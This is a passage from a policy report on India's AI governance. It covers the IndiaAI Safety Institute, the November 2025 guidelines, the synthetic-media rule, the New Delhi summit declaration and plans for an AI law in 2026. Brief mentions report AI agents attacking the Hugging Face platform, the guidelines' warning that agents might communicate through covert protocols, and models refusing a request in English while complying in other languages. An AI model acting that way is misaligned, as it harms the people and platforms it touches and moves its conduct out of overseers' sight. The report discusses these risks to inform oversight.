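Sudeep Shrivastava's account is more recent, and Shrivastava was in a position to know, having become the Mission's chief operating officer in June 2026, according to NewKerala's *Saurabh Vijay Takes Charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission, Driving AI Ecosystem* (2026). At a telecoms conference in New Delhi on 7 October, Shrivastava said that the Mission had 13 safety projects and intended to add more after the Institute was formally constituted. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) only paraphrases this remark, so the exact wording is uncertain. But it fits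 the other evidence, particularly the unchanged number of projects and the lack of a named director.

Most likely, "established" meant only that the minister had announced the Institute. In practice it seems to be a name for research grants and a planned network, both run by the Mission's own staff. The lack of a separate legal identity matters little in itself, since Britain's institute has none either, being part of a government department. The lack of a known team is more serious, because nobody clearly has the job of testing models. MeitY's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend giving the Institute resources to provide technical expertise on trust and safety, which suggests that it was not yet fully operating.

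By then, several people outside the Mission were impatient. On 1 October 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* warned that if India waited, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world". Its headline implies that the body announced 20 months earlier does not count. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) was politer. It praised India's guidelines but saw a need for "an operational layer of experts" to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems full-time. Ravindran was not a hostile critic, having led the drafting of the government's first governance report.

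Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the same conference as Shrivastava that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models, come first in almost any programme of safety testing and are in the first part of the Institute's mandate. The project on agricultural models is supposed to produce some, so Vatsa's complaint may soon be out of date. It still has some credibility, because IIT Jodhpur holds two of the Mission's 13 grants and has no obvious interest in belittling the programme.

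### Indian harms and frontier models

Britain's institute, by contrast, grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that ministers set up in 2023. Sahiba describes the institute as running like a start-up within the state. By June 2024 it had tested five models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it concentrates on serious threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its own specialists do much of the testing, often with early access that AI companies grant voluntarily. The Indian design also relies on voluntary cooperation, but it spreads the work over many institutions and starts from harms that people in India already face.

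There is a good case for that starting point. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in Marathi, and testing for caste prejudice requires people who can recognise it. Sahiba argued for safety checks on particular uses in sectors such as health care and finance, and for attention to harms that arise in India's social and linguistic setting. Participants in Ikigai Law's roundtable asked for benchmarks that cover many languages and warned against copying Western approaches to safety. A network of Indian universities is much better placed to do this work than a team in London.

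Officials also argue that frontier risks are less pressing for India. In September 2026, amid calls abroad to slow AI development, sources in MeitY contrasted India's focus on useful applications with worries about frontier models, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) similarly argued that India is not yet pushing the frontier, so spreading AI more widely and managing the consequences are more immediate concerns.

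A country can be harmed by a dangerous model it did not build, which weakens this argument. Shrivastava seemed to accept this in October 2026, citing two foreign examples to show that India urgently needed guardrails. One was Mythos, a powerful model that the American company Anthropic had restricted. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, by OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. None of the Mission's 13 projects seems designed to detect either kind of danger.

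The hub-and-spoke model is also less suited to this work. Companies sometimes let outsiders test a model before release, but they worry about leaks and would probably rather deal with one vetted team than with cells on a dozen campuses. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons produce results that nobody should circulate widely. The Institute could have a small team at the hub test frontier models and leave languages and local harms to the cells. That would fit the existing mandate but require staff that the hub seems to lack.

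### India and the international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form an international network of AI safety institutes. Members were to share testing resources, exchange findings and cooperate in monitoring harms. India did not sign, although it joined the wider ministerial statement in Seoul, which also endorsed such institutes. Participants in Ikigai Law's roundtable thought India needed to join the network to influence international standards. India does not appear to have joined since.

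The government has put more emphasis on the United Nations. In July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the global dialogue on AI governance had to take place there, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Singh added that countries of the Global South must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they can participate meaningfully. India has a sensible reason to prefer the UN to a group that began with mostly rich members, because it and other developing countries have UN seats by right.

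In late September 2026 the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and to hold further talks in November. Shrivastava objected that two countries alone should not set the rules on AI safety, and said that India should take part in the consultations. India's size and its role as a summit host give that demand some force. A working institute would strengthen it, especially if it could show the other governments how their companies' models behave in Hindi or Tamil.

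## Light-touch regulation and the summit agenda, November 2025 to December 2026

On 5 November 2025, fifteen weeks before the summit opened, MeitY released the final version of its AI guidelines, which advised against a separate AI law. The summit took the same approach, ending with a declaration built from voluntary initiatives. Less than eight months later, Vaishnaw promised a paper on regulating AI, and soon afterwards he spoke of a law. The paper had not appeared by 6 December 2026.

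### The guidelines of November 2025

The guidelines were meant to put the January 2025 draft into practice, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025). A committee that MeitY had formed in July wrote them. The committee adapted its seven guiding principles, or sutras, from a report on AI in finance that a committee of India's central bank had published in August. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) list them as trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, "understandable by design", and a combined principle of safety, resilience and sustainability.

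Most of these principles would fit any government's list. The exception is innovation over restraint, under which officials should favour responsible innovation over caution, "all other things being equal". The principle reflects the committee's instincts, but it would settle few real disputes because other things are seldom equal in hard cases.

The committee wanted sector regulators to govern the uses of AI, and nobody to regulate the underlying technology. Like the subcommittee behind the January draft, it thought existing law already covered many harms, including deepfakes. It said the data protection law of 2023 covers developers who train models on personal data without consent, but that law was not yet in force when the committee wrote. The committee concluded that India needed no separate AI law, based on "the current assessment of risks", and made clear that this conclusion was provisional.

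The committee found several gaps in existing law. The Information Technology Act dates from 2000, and its definition of an intermediary includes cyber cafes but leaves it unclear whether chatbots qualify. Intermediaries are immune from liability for other people's content if they do not select or modify it. The committee thought this immunity would probably not protect many systems that generate content, so AI companies may be more exposed to lawsuits than the term "light-touch regulation" implies. The committee also wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

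On copyright, it noted that India's research exceptions do not cover commercial use. It favoured allowing developers to mine text and data, with protection for rights holders, but left the decision to a separate committee under the industry department.

The committee relied mainly on voluntary measures to address new risks. Companies would publish the results of attacks on their own models, certify their own compliance and watch one another for violations. In return, the government could offer public endorsement, technical help or access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products with some legal immunity. These rewards might sway an Indian start-up, but they give a large American developer little reason to change. The committee admitted that voluntary commitments cannot be enforced, and expected regulators to make some of them compulsory as the industry matured.

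It gave more weight to the possible loss of control over AI than the Mission's research projects do. It warned that AI agents might communicate through covert protocols, and recommended audit trails, human review of critical decisions, and automatic circuit breakers for systems too fast for people to supervise. It did not propose a body with the power to inspect models for these dangers.

The main institutional proposal was an AI Governance Group, much like the coordinating committee in the January draft. A Technology & Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. Sector regulators would keep their enforcement powers, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute would provide research and testing. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from the week before the summit, still lists the Institute among bodies to be established.

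The committee also set out a timetable in which the government would suggest legal amendments in the short term, pass them in the medium term and draft new laws in the long term if the risks required it. A dedicated AI law was therefore possible, though the committee does not seem to have expected one soon.

### A binding rule on synthetic media

India took a much stricter approach to AI-generated content online. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the rules under the Information Technology Act to cover synthetic media, meaning audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered to seem real. Platforms must ensure that such material carries a label, and the largest ones must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. The amendment also cut the time for removing unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three.

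These duties go back to the March 2024 advisory, which asked companies to label deepfakes. Unlike the advisory, rules under the Act have legal force, and a platform that ignores them can lose its immunity for what users post.

The amendment took effect on 20 February, the day after delegates at the summit gathered to adopt a declaration full of voluntary measures. The two are more consistent than they seem, because India's light touch applies to people who build AI and much less to companies that distribute its output. The government has regulated online content for years and has ministries, rules and established practices for it, but it has nothing comparable for examining models.

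### The summit's themes and the Mission's pillars

The summit had its own three sutras (People, Planet and Progress) and seven working groups, which the organisers called chakras. India chaired every group alongside international co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The table matches each group with the closest part of the IndiaAI Mission and with the final declaration's initiative on the group's subject.

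| Working group | Closest Mission pillar | Initiative in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Compute Capacity, Innovation Centre, Datasets Platform | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Application Development Initiative | Global AI Impact Commons, for sharing successful uses |
| Human capital | FutureSkills | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
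| Safe and trusted AI | Safe & Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, for sharing tools and benchmarks |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Datasets Platform, in part | Platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Science | Compute Capacity, in part | Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | None | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

Four of the seven groups have a clear counterpart in the Mission. The resources group has the closest match because IndiaAI's background note for the summit defines critical resources as datasets, computing infrastructure and advanced models. Each of these has its own Mission pillar, and together those pillars receive 65% of the Mission's budget. Energy use has no pillar, and science is connected to the Mission only because academics can apply for subsidised GPUs. Startup Financing, which receives almost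 a fifth of the budget, has no working group of its own.

The details of the summit agenda are better evidence of the Mission's influence than broad themes such as skills and inclusion, which would probably have appeared on any developing country's agenda. The background note lists four kinds of safety tool that poorer countries lack: machine unlearning, privacy-enhancing technology, algorithmic auditing and automated detection of bias. The Mission's first round of safety grants, chosen in October 2024, had funded work on all four. Machine unlearning is an unusually specialised subject for a summit of heads of government, so the organisers probably took it from their own list of projects.

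The note's safety theme is meant to give countries technical means of governing AI instead of "relying solely on regulatory instruments that may stifle innovation". This is the "techno-legal" approach that the January draft suggested and the final guidelines kept. The guidelines include the example of an Indian scheme that uses digital consent tokens to control who may use a person's data.

### What the declaration contains

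By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. That is a diplomatic success, given that both the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier.

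India got these signatures on a text that requires very little of anyone. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the version published by the AI Impact Summit (2026). For most of the initiatives, the signatories only "take note" of what the working groups produced, which in diplomatic language does not amount to support.

The signatories recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and take note of the charter, a "voluntary and non-binding framework" for promoting access to them. The text does not mention chips or computing power by name. The signatories also did not set up a fund, agree on a target or pledge any GPU-hours to poorer countries. At home, by contrast, India had set a price for access and paid up to 40% of the cost.

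The working group was called Safe and Trusted AI, but the matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", and the word "safety" does not appear in the text. The signatories note that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They endorse industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation, much as India's guidelines do. The change from "safe" to "secure" may have been needed to get the United States to sign, though there is no direct evidence of that. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

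Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which AI companies made separately. Under the first, companies are to produce evidence on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is about testing models in more languages and cultural settings, which is also one of the Institute's aims. At Seoul in 2024, leading developers had promised to explain how they would handle severe risks and when they would refuse to release a model. The Delhi commitments are useful but deal with much less dangerous problems.

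### How far domestic policy shaped the agenda

The same ministry ran the Mission, wrote the guidelines and organised the summit, so some overlap was almost inevitable. The drafting committee asked India to "deliver tangible outcomes" as summit host and suggested that India's approach could benefit other countries in the Global South. In its summary, PIB described the guidelines as released at the summit, though MeitY had published them three months earlier. India also used the summit to launch domestic models and announce more GPUs.

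But the agenda had been changing before India took charge of it. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment essay collection, Nidhi Singh describes how it gradually broadened from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley, through Seoul and Paris, to the practical effects of AI. The title of the Paris statement already included "People and the Planet", two of the three sutras. Paris had also dealt with work and energy, and energy is the subject that fits the Mission least.

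The Mission and the summit could also resemble each other because both came from India's earlier diplomacy and AI policy, without either having caused the other. Before the Cabinet approved the Mission, India had already used the slogan "AI for All" in its first national AI strategy in 2018 and spoken for developing countries during its G20 presidency in 2023.

Other governments limited what any host could do. More than 100 countries took part in the working groups, according to PIB. The United States had turned down even a non-binding text in Paris, so it was very unlikely to accept binding rules in Delhi. The voluntary wording is therefore weak evidence of how much influence India had, because India wanted it and the United States would have insisted on it.

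Domestic policy probably had its greatest effect on the methods the summit promoted. The list of safety tools and the preference for technical governance over regulation look distinctly Indian, as does the emphasis on shared platforms, since the Mission had already built one for datasets. The general turn away from catastrophic risk does not, because it had already happened at the Paris summit. Another host from the Global South would probably also have held a summit about access, but with less attention to safety tools such as machine unlearning.

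### A trade fair or an overdue debate

The summit's exhibition had over 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, and its organisers extended it by a day to cope with the crowds. Critics writing for TechPolicy.Press thought India, like France before it, had treated the summit mainly as a trade event. They also complained that company bosses had a round table with government leaders, while trade unions and human rights groups had no comparable platform.

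A minor incident at the exhibition was awkward for a government that was promoting home-grown technology. A representative of Galgotias University presented a robot dog as the university's work, and viewers online recognised it as a commercial model from the Chinese company Unitree. Vaishnaw had shared a video of the robot, but the video later disappeared from his account. The university apologised and had to leave its stall.

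Defenders of the summit see it as a necessary correction. Singh argues that it prioritised questions that the earlier, safety-oriented meetings had neglected. This view is reasonable, because a farmer who cannot use a chatbot in her own language, or a researcher who cannot afford a GPU, gains little from an agreement on testing frontier models.

Access to computing power deserved a summit, but the delegates did not agree to provide any, which weakens the defenders' case. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, because the event did more for companies selling products than for countries short of computing power. The charter could still lead to wider access, but it doesn't commit anyone to work towards it.

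### The move towards regulation in 2026

In April 2026 the government formed the AI Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body advised by an expert committee. This put the guidelines' main institutional proposal into effect, with "Economic" added to the name.

Around the middle of the year, officials were also discussing a larger budget for the Mission and a new structure based on sovereignty, safety, talent and research, according to Telecomlive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion*. They cited recent restrictions on access to advanced AI systems, probably including Anthropic's on Mythos. They also argued that the world already had tens of thousands of open-source models, so building another was no longer the main question. As one of the four themes, safety would presumably get much more than its original 0.2% of the budget.

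In July Krishnan made a case for legal guardrails, arguing that existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI caused but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, mentions cyber threats and deepfakes as reasons for the rethink. The argument is consistent with the guidelines, whose committee had tied its advice to the risks of the time. But the committee had put new laws in the last stage of its plan, and Krishnan was raising the subject after only eight months.

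On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He called safety in the use of AI "the most important point", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), and described deepfakes as a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society. He also thought legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for its risks. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, adds skills, inclusion and a "human-first approach" to the planned themes. These additional themes closely resemble those of the summit programme.

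Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, telling a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasts this with the government's statement to the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that a single law for all sectors was not needed at that stage. Vaishnaw did not set out any draft obligations. His earlier emphasis on deepfakes and "techno-legal" solutions suggests that a law might extend the existing content rules, a much smaller change than requiring powerful models to be tested or licensed.

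The month passed without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to global concern about AI and encryption. The explanation makes some sense, because a paper drafted around deepfakes in early October could look badly out of date if new models threaten the encryption that protects banks and private messages. The Mission's chief operating officer had already pointed to the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for guardrails.

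But developers now release new models so often that a ministry waiting for a pause would never publish. Slow drafting may also be part of the explanation. The industry department's committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. It had not prepared one by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The legal questions the committee has to answer do not depend on the latest model.
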